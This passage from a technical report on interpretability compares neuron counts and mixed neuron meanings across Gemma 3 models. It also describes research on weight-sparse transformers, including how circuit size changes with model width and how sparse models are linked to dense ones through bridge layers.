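| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 6 | 26 | 180,000 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 4 | 34 | 348,000 |
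| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 4 | 48 | 737,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 4 | 62 | 1,333,000 |

The largest model has 7.4 times as many neurons as the smallest. Unlike a difference in dictionary width, this is a real difference between the models. Comparing neuron counts can still mislead, because a neuron in one model may not carry the same amount of meaning as a neuron in the other.

To measure how mixed the neurons' meanings are, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten text excerpts for each of two units and asked it which unit another excerpt belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations. A lenient pruning threshold therefore adds neurons to the graph and makes their meanings less clear.

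Neurons with mixed meanings can raise or lower a circuit's node count. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three such neurons in one layer, which has no dedicated "red" neuron. If a larger model had a dedicated neuron, its circuit would have one node where the smaller model's has three. Mixing lowers the count when a small model uses one neuron for two concepts that a larger model separates. On a prompt that involves both concepts, the small model's circuit has one node and the larger model's has two.

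It is unclear whether neurons become less mixed as models grow. The 25-point rise in neuron features' share of activations between Gemma 3 1B and 27B, measured in one layer per model, could mean that more neurons in the larger models have a single clear meaning. But the share does not rise steadily under a stricter definition of a neuron feature and an average over the second half of the layers. It is then 48%, 53%, 43% and 55% for the four models.

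More neurons may lead to narrower ones, much as a wider dictionary leads to narrower features. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the word-pair test on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of many small MLPs. It has about 92,000 neurons per layer, nine times as many as Gemma 3 4B. The best neurons in its small MLPs matched the word pair 20.1% of the time, compared with almost never in Gemma 3 4B.

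Researchers could plot neuron count against faithfulness for all the Gemma 3 models without training a dictionary. The curves would show how many neurons each model needs to reach a given faithfulness, but not whether a larger model performs more steps or just divides the same steps among more neurons.

### Models trained with sparse weights

Another approach is to train the model itself so that its circuits are small. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many coordinates.

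The team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance with every node outside it set to its average activation. The nodes, which include neurons and individual attention channels, are parts of the model, so dictionary error can't cause any of them to be missed.

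The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues measure circuit size mainly by counting edges, which are nonzero weights between nodes. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Counting edges probably exaggerates the difference in the number of nodes. If ten neurons read from the same ten coordinates, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model with the same nodes might have only 20.

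### Larger models with smaller circuits

The team also varied the size of the sparse models, keeping the number of layers constant and widening the residual stream. In these experiments, circuit size and capability did not have a fixed relationship:

| Change | Capability | Circuits for the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| More weights set to zero, same total number | worse | smaller |
| Wider model, same number of nonzero weights | better | smaller |
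| More training text | better | generally larger |

The second row conflicts with the expectation that more capable models have larger circuits. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has fewer connections per neuron, so it may have room to represent concepts separately. Some of the reduction in circuit size could also result from how it is measured, since neurons with fewer connections contribute fewer edges.

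In the ordinary Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues studied, circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks grew with model size. Those models became deeper as well as wider and had no limit on nonzero weights, so the two results are compatible. But a model can evidently become larger and better at predicting text while its circuit for a given task shrinks.

This evidence comes from specially trained models. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, and they have not managed to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. Even if the method works well, they expect the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large.

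Sparse training does not fully separate meanings either. Lin and colleagues show a neuron in one of these models that activates most positively on the Python keyword "for" and most negatively on the function "sorted". Counting neurons would treat these two roles as one node. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

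### From sparse models back to dense ones

Some of the mechanisms may exist in dense models too. One sparse model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text to determine whether to close a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this circuit that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The prediction was correct, and dense models of similar capability made the same kind of mistake. They may use a similar method, but the shared mistake does not show how many neurons they use for it.

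To link sparse and dense models more directly, the team trained sparse models together with a small dense model. Layers called bridges translate activations between the sparse and dense models. When the team changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, deciding whether to end a line with a colon.

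The team notes that a bridge can be viewed as a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's residual activations. Bridges therefore have the same problems as a learned dictionary, because the translation is inexact and researchers have to choose the sparse model's width and number of nonzero weights. To compare a small and a large dense model through bridges, they would have to match these choices between the two sparse models.
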